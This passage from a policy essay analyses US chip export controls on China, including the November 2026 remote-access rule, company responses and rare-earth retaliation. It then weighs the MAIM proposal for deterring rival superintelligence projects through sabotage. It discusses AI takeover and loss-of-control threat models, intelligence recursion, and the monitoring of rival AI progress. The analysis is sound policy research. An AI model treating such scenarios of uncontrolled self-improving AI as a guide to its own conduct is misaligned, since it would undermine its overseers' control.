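The rule on remote access closed one of the largest gaps, and companies reported an effect within days. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said on a call on 18 November that the next version of the company's Hunyuan model would take longer to train, and that the rule "sets everyone back in China." But Ganglani reported that Tencent expected no effect on its cloud business, because it mostly runs finished models and can do so on a small number of Chinese chips. *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the call, adds that Tencent had withdrawn from some prepaid contracts for computing power.

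Alibaba was more confident but also expected trouble. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that cloud revenue growth, which was 53% in the latest quarter, could slow to between 30% and 45% before returning to at least 50% by 2028. The Chinese outlet Caixin reported that Alibaba might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, and that the company expected its new AI computing power after 2027 to come mainly from its own chip company, T-Head. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) reported that Alibaba was already training the next version of its Qwen model on T-Head's chips. Wu told investors that "domestic computing power is developing faster than we expected", according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). Alibaba has a reason to praise the chips because it plans to list T-Head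 on the stock market. Its lower growth forecast is more believable because it was bad news for shareholders.

Smaller companies have fewer alternatives. An analyst at Maybank expected start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax to suffer most, because they would have to rent from their larger competitors. The analyst told Kok and colleagues that at least two companies that build servers with Nvidia's chips had suspended deliveries to South-East Asia. Bankers also paused a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was running at 98% of capacity, and DeepSeek and other buyers were waiting more than a year for the latest chips.

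The estimates of rented compute give a rough upper bound on the delay. If Chinese companies lost all of it and the 2.3 million H100 equivalents in China grew by half in 2027, to 3.5 million, they would end the year with only slightly more than the 3.3 million they have now at home and abroad, a delay of about 11 months. If the domestic stock doubled instead, the delay would be about seven months. The real delay should be smaller, since BIS may grant some licences and developers can keep renting below the limit. But these figures assume that smuggling continues, and Nvidia and its partners have become much more careful about shipments to the region.

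In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an industry analyst told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time". The analyst thought that China could still match or beat the United States in making AI cheap and widely available. That aim is sensible for a country short of training chips, but achieving it would not ease an American fear that China might reach a dangerous capability first.

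### A growing lead or a stronger competitor

Supporters of the controls expect the American lead to grow as frontier research needs more compute. A company can make up for 2,000 missing chips with clever engineering, but making up for a million is much harder. The growing use of AI in research strengthens this argument, because automated researchers also run on chips. In the illustrative Cobb-Douglas formula, permanently halving a programme's compute lengthens a 24-month project to 36 months. If AI did all the research, the same cut would also halve the programme's labour, and the project would take 48 months.

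Opponents reply that the controls have given Chinese chipmakers customers who cannot buy from Nvidia, which no subsidy could have done. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said the company once had about 95% of China's market for AI chips. The Hutong analyst put its share at 55% by 2025. Every Chinese company that adapts its software to Huawei's or T-Head's chips makes those chips more useful to the next company. Lau expected the November rule to "speed up" the domestic industry, and Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) reported that experts agreed.

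China was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national investment fund in 2014, and American sanctions on Huawei in 2019 and 2020 had already shown the danger of depending on foreign technology. The chip controls therefore accelerated an existing policy, though nobody can say by how many years. Extra demand also helps Chinese manufacturers only if they can expand production. SMIC's monthly capacity grew by about 10% in the year to September 2026, from about 1.02 million to 1.12 million wafers, and most of that growth was for older kinds of chip. The analyst in Global Times named the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck, and the controls on tools deny China those machines.

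The controls on chipmaking tools thus limit the harm that the controls on chips would otherwise do to American interests. Relaxing the chip controls would help China sooner, but relaxing the tool controls would help it more in the long run. The US government seems to have understood this, since it offered China the H200 but not better chipmaking tools. In late November it was reportedly considering tighter limits on these tools and on AI memory.

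The disagreement is largely about when the decisive advances in AI will come. Alibaba expects T-Head's production to increase substantially in 2027 or 2028, and its forecast for cloud growth implies that the worst effects of the November rule will last a year or two. Someone who expects the decisive advances within that period should value the delay highly and worry less about Huawei's position in 2035, while someone who expects a contest lasting decades should worry that the United States is giving up influence over China's chip supply for a head start of several months. AI has recently advanced faster than most forecasters expected, which favours the first view.

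### Rare earths and other retaliation

China can respond with its own export controls. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, weapons and chipmaking machines, and dominates the supply of several other minerals. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in some chips. In December 2024 it banned their export to the United States, one day after BIS announced its new limits on memory and tools.

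On 29 September 2025, BIS announced the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by such companies. China responded on 9 October with controls on rare earths that also covered some foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese material. Trump and President Xi Jinping met at the end of October, and each side agreed to suspend its new measures. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) took effect on 10 November.

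China had already pressured Washington into suspending one export control, so its threat to do so again is believable. However, the suspended rule was a new one that affected thousands of ordinary companies, and Washington kept the controls that mattered most to AI, the limits on advanced chips and chipmaking tools. A year later, it extended the suspension for two months (BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026)), and it issued the rule on remote access only a week after that extension took effect. China's commerce ministry said on 17 November that it "firmly opposed" the remote-access rule, which it accused of disrupting global supply chains.

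Rare-earth controls, like chip controls, encourage the other side to find new suppliers. The United States and its allies have been paying for mines and refineries since 2025. Refining rare earths is dirty and unprofitable but much easier than making advanced chips, so China may lose its advantage sooner than the United States does. Until then, Chinese retaliation could also slow American AI, since data centres and chipmaking machines contain parts made with Chinese minerals.

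### Lifting the controls

Export controls are legally easy to withdraw. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule by publishing a short notice and did not have to consult the public first. Trump's decision on the H200 became a rule in just over five weeks.

But withdrawing restrictions has not restored the trade. Washington offered both the H20 and the H200, and each time Chinese officials discouraged or blocked their own companies from buying. Lohn thought that Beijing wanted to protect domestic suppliers even if that caused shortages, and that it feared relying on technology that a foreign government could cut off in a crisis. Repeated changes to American policy justify that fear. A company that rebuilt its systems around the H200 in January 2026, for example, would have been in difficulty by November.

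China's investment in chips will also outlast the US controls that encouraged it. Its new plants will keep making chips, and its engineers will still know how to train models on Huawei's hardware. But Nvidia's chips remain better, and Chinese companies want them enough to smuggle or rent them. If Beijing allowed free imports, many companies would probably switch back, and Huawei would lose some of the revenue that pays for its next chips. Beijing's refusal to admit the H200s suggests that its officials think so too. China's shift to its own chips therefore depends partly on Beijing's import policy, which a future government could reverse.

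Beijing might value looser US limits on remote access to chips more than another offer to sell it chips. It tolerated overseas rental for years, perhaps because rented chips add to what domestic suppliers can provide and stay outside the country. The United States could also easily revoke rental licences, since BIS could tell a data centre in Malaysia to end the service but cannot recover an H200 from Shenzhen. The time for such an offer may be short, because a president can suspend a BIS rule within days but only Congress can repeal a law. Michael McCaul, a senior Republican in the House, said on 29 November that he expected both parties to support chip export legislation in the next Congress, according to Tao.

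## Proposals to deter a rival AI project by threatening to disable it

Some strategists expect nuclear powers to be tempted to disable one another's AI projects, as Israel and the United States tried to disable Iran's centrifuges. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed making this a standing threat, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now heads Meta's AI group. MAIM relies on force, but the arguments about it are also relevant to sanctions, which raise similar problems of timing and resolve.

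### The argument for MAIM

The first premise is that superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would let a state with sole control of it dominate all others. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, argued that such a state could develop new weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even find a way to disarm a nuclear power. Russia, for instance, would not trust an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. They thought the most likely route to superintelligence was an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research needed to build better AI. If the developer lost control of the resulting AI, its allies would be in danger too.

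The second premise is that rivals can see such projects and disable them. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide underground easily. Most companies guard their secrets poorly, and few suppliers make the best chips. The third is that a state that fears domination and can disable the project will do so, or threaten to. The fourth is that a state that expects this will not race for superintelligence alone, so AI will advance more slowly, with each side watching the other. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this would last some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

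MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state threatens to attack before its rival succeeds, rather than to retaliate after being attacked. The threats form an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps with a chance for the rival to back down at each one. The steps are spying, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

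States would also have to leave their own projects somewhat exposed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) pointed out that security would need to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for other governments to watch the project and sabotage it. Nobody knows whether any level of security would meet both conditions.

### Whether a small lead is dangerous

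In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubted that superintelligence would let one country dominate the others. They argued that the leader might never get far ahead, since China was only about six months behind in 2025 and could probably steal a model. They also argued that nuclear arsenals could probably survive an AI-assisted first strike.

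A reader who defended MAIM replied that a short lead could become a large one if AI sped up research. Suppose the leader's research became ten times faster. A four-month lead would then be worth 40 months of progress at the old pace. This answers the point about short leads well, but not the one about nuclear arsenals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, added that such rapid progress would make it more likely that nobody controlled the result. That is a reason for the leader not to race, but it would hardly reassure a rival.

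Deterrence depends on what governments believe. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) thought policymakers were likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they experienced it directly. But the paper also quoted President Trump's declaration in September 2026 that whoever wins AI wins.

### Where to draw the red line

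Hendrycks suggests drawing the red line at an intelligence recursion carried out by thousands of AI systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt frontier AI development, thinks that line comes too late. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line: nobody can reach the forbidden goal without crossing it, the other side can monitor it, and both sides can understand it. The threatening state must also have the means and the will to act. The threatened harm must outweigh the expected gain, and the rival must respond to incentives at all.

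A recursion does badly on the first three. Once one is under way, there may be little time to stop it. A developer can also approach it in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. For example, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026. A foreign government would struggle to say whether 26%, 60% or 95% was the point at which to act, and it would not have Anthropic's internal records.

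Hendrycks and Khoja replied that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no state has tested how destructive it would have to be. A state could also use a first, mild act of sabotage to warn a rival that it had gone too far. This works only if the rival notices the sabotage and does not mistake it for an accident.

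MIRI would set the threshold much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors can count buildings and chips more easily than they can judge how much research an AI does by itself. But such limits would also hold back harmless and useful AI, and governments would have to accept them before seeing the danger.

### Whether a state would notice in time

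MIRI thinks a state that missed the start of a recursion might have only days or weeks to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections put months to years between full automation of AI research and superintelligence. Spies could also watch the preparations. But AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argued that following a rival's progress reliably is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Satellite photos of a data centre don't show what its chips are computing, and even developers are often surprised by what a new model can do.

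Inspections would help, and MAIM's proponents think the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. MIRI found this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it needs inspections to detect. It could threaten to attack other targets until the rival let inspectors in, but that would be blackmail, which states usually resist.

Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, but the bombing of June 2025 also ended inspections at the sites it hit. If an attack on a data centre had the same effect, the attacker would know less about the project when it needed to decide whether to strike again.

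### How much time an attack would buy

Sabotage would probably delay a well-funded project without ending it. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to an earlier version if somebody corrupts the current one. MIRI reported that in exercises where players act out an AI race, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret and both continued more slowly. These were only games, and there were few of them, but sabotage had not stopped AI development in any. Bombing similarly seems to have delayed Iran's nuclear programme without ending it.

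Destroying chips may set a project back only briefly, because the stock grows so fast. Suppose a project's compute is due to double every six months, and an attack destroys 90% of what it has today. If all the planned deliveries still arrive, a year later the project has 3.1 times its original compute instead of 4 times, which puts it about two months behind its plan. If the attacker could also stop deliveries, the project would still have only a tenth of its original compute. An export control could therefore make the damage from a strike last much longer, at least against a country that cannot make its own chips.

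Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expected that, even without new chips, better software would reduce the computing power AI developers needed, until they could pass today's frontier without huge data centres. They concluded that deterrence could slow AI for a while but not hold it back permanently.

Even a short delay can help the attacker a great deal. If China is four months behind the United States, setting the United States back by six months puts China ahead. But the United States would then have the same reason to attack China. Repeated attacks by both states would delay frontier AI, which people who fear the technology itself might welcome, but would also keep the two states close to war.

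### Whether retaliation would follow

Wildeford and Delaney saw retaliation as MAIM's biggest problem. The 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so a Chinese leader thinking of attacking an American data centre might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cited the same kind of vague threat as proof that deterrence works without precise red lines. If that threat has protected the American power grid, it may protect American data centres too, and then nobody can restrain American AI by threatening sabotage.

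Rendall and colleagues also found it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that looked harmless. They thought war was more likely if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself rapidly. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis rather than tolerate Soviet missiles nearby, and a government that foresaw its own subjugation might accept a greater risk.

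Hendrycks and Khoja argued that critics were blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They said that without agreed steps and regular talks, frightened states would attack earlier and with less warning. That defence is convincing if states would consider such attacks anyway. Otherwise, teaching governments to see a large training run as an act of war creates a new danger. Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, rated the risk of war as high both in a world of mutual sabotage and in one where the United States races ahead. They rated the risk of losing control of AI as lower in the world of mutual sabotage.

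### Whether the threat would restrain anyone

Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND objected that threatening to disable a project might not deter a state determined to build superintelligence, because it would lose just as much by abandoning the project voluntarily. MIRI added that delay is a weak deterrent when the rival could gain permanent dominance, so the attacker might have to threaten targets outside AI, at a much greater risk of escalation.

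Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM would be useful even against such a state. The state would have to protect its data centres with money it could otherwise spend on research. If it refused all inspections and talks, other governments would know what it intended. Hendrycks and Khoja still doubted that any state would persist once it expected a strong response.

In a later article, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney put odds on the whole argument, assuming that the United States leads and China interferes. Delaney gave a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, there was a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which Delaney described as the chance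 that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months. By Delaney's own definitions, however, the second step already includes that delay, so the chance of a delay is 42%, and 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. In the remaining 17%, China attacks and delays American AI by at least six months but the United States keeps going, which carries most of the danger of MAIM with little of the restraint.

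These are one analyst's judgements, and small changes matter. If each step had an 80% chance, the product would be 51%.

### Sanctions as a first warning

A government could impose sanctions before it tried any step on MAIM's escalation ladder. Delaney listed sanctions and export controls separately from the attacks, as other ways to apply pressure. Chip controls, like sabotage, make a project less likely to succeed, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Financial sanctions are deterrence by punishment, because they make a country worse off even if its project succeeds.

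Sanctions can show resolve because they also hurt the country that imposes them. A government that gives up billions of dollars in exports over a rival's AI project is probably serious about its objections. American resolve has been harder to read from the chip rules. Washington's offer to let China buy the H200 in return for a quarter of the proceeds looks more like a price than a warning. Rendall and colleagues took the repeated loosening of the rules as a sign that the United States was not consistently trying to win a race. Chinese officials would have learned little from this record about which AI projects Washington would refuse to tolerate.

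A sanction already in force is also of little use as a threat. China gains nothing by holding back from building superintelligence if American chip controls will stay in place regardless. The United States would have to keep some measures in reserve to deter China, or promise to lift existing ones in return for restraint. Keeping measures in reserve conflicts with slowing China as much as possible now.

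The states with the most reason to fear being left behind often have the least economic leverage. The United States leads in AI and controls the dollar system and much of the chip supply chain. China can at least restrict rare earth exports. Russia has far less to withhold, so sanctions are hardly available as a first step for states like it. Hendrycks and Khoja thought that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leader's models.

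### Sanctions as a penalty for breaking an agreement

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum preferred international agreements to both racing and MAIM. States might, for example, agree on safety tests or agree not to build AI beyond a certain level. Any such agreement would need strong enforcement, perhaps even against small violations. They found few concrete proposals for enforcing one and suggested severe economic sanctions as a starting point.

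They used a simple game to show how racing can tempt each side even though both would be better off abstaining. If neither of two states races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. The numbers only rank the outcomes, but treating them as real amounts shows how large a sanction would have to be. If the penalty for racing is more than 1, neither state gains by breaking an agreement the other is keeping. If it is more than 2, each state does better by abstaining, whatever the other does.

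However, a state that wins the race may be able to force others to lift their sanctions. If it thinks there is a 50% chance of that, a penalty deters it only as much as a certain penalty half the size. The more strongly a government believes that superintelligence brings total dominance, the less it will worry about sanctions afterwards.

Someone also has to impose the penalty. An AI agreement could copy the snapback clause in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, so that no single state could veto the penalty. The United States and China trade enough that sanctions would badly hurt either one. But sanctions would also hurt the country imposing them, so each government would be tempted to overlook small violations. Lighter penalties for those violations would be easier to impose.

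An agreement backed by sanctions has one clear advantage over MAIM. If a government wrongly accuses a rival of cheating, it can apologise and lift the sanctions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that limited, agreed forms of enforcement were unlikely to increase the risk of military escalation.

### When a sanction comes too late

Economic pressure usually takes time, and a rival project may finish before the pressure has its full effect. For example, a ban on chip sales might take a year to have its full effect because the installed chips keep running. If the ban eventually leaves a project with half the compute it would otherwise have, the illustrative Cobb-Douglas formula gives a research speed of 66% of what it would have been. If the speed falls steadily to that level over the year, a project that was six months from superintelligence finishes less than three weeks late. If the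 ban has no effect until the year is over, it doesn't delay that project.

The same ban, imposed three years before the goal, would delay the project by about 15 months. If the rival's compute would otherwise double every six months, the delay could not exceed six months, but an early ban would still cause a much longer delay than a late one.

Some measures, such as cutting off compute rented abroad, work faster. If a Chinese project rented 30% of its compute abroad, roughly the estimated average for Chinese companies, and lost it overnight, its last six months of work would take about six weeks longer. If the data centres instead had 90 days to comply, as under the American rule of November 2026, the delay would be about three weeks.

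A threat of sanctions could in principle work at once, because leaders can foresee a recession. But leaders who expect superintelligence in six months have little reason to fear a recession a year away. They may think the new technology will make up for the lost trade, or that nobody will dare to continue the sanctions.

Sanctions are therefore most useful early, when governments have the least evidence that they are needed. By the time a rival's AI is clearly improving itself, only faster measures could make much difference, and most of those on MAIM's escalation ladder are violent. MIRI's red lines would reduce this problem because they come earlier. If a state treats building a very large data centre as the violation, chip controls and sanctions may still have years to work.

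### Sanctions against theft and sabotage

Other proposals would use sanctions to protect AI projects. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society for *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July. The specialists rated a national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of American AI as the most important priority they considered, but it was not on their list of the ten most cost-effective.

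The strategy would commit the United States to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if a foreign state stole a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or attacked AI infrastructure. A detailed and largely classified plan would guide officials, while a shorter and vaguer public statement would warn adversaries. Gekker and colleagues noted that no American office was responsible for producing such a plan. The US government can usually work out who was behind a major cyberattack, but it often struggles to prove this in public. This is a bigger problem for sanctions than for secret retaliation, because the government has to persuade allies and foreign banks to join in.

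Timing is less of a problem when sanctions are meant to deter the theft of a model, because a state that steals one can still be sanctioned a year later. A state that expects this may decide that the theft isn't worth it. But sanctions would not recover the model, and a state that thought the stolen model would save it from domination might accept the economic damage.

This strategy conflicts with MAIM, because Hendrycks and his colleagues want each side's AI projects to remain open to sabotage, while Gekker and colleagues want to discourage anyone from sabotaging American ones. If the United States protected its projects successfully, China would lose its least violent ways of restraining them. A state that can steal the leader's model also has less reason to fear being left behind, so sanctions that stopped China from stealing American models might give it more reason to attack the data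 centres that run them.
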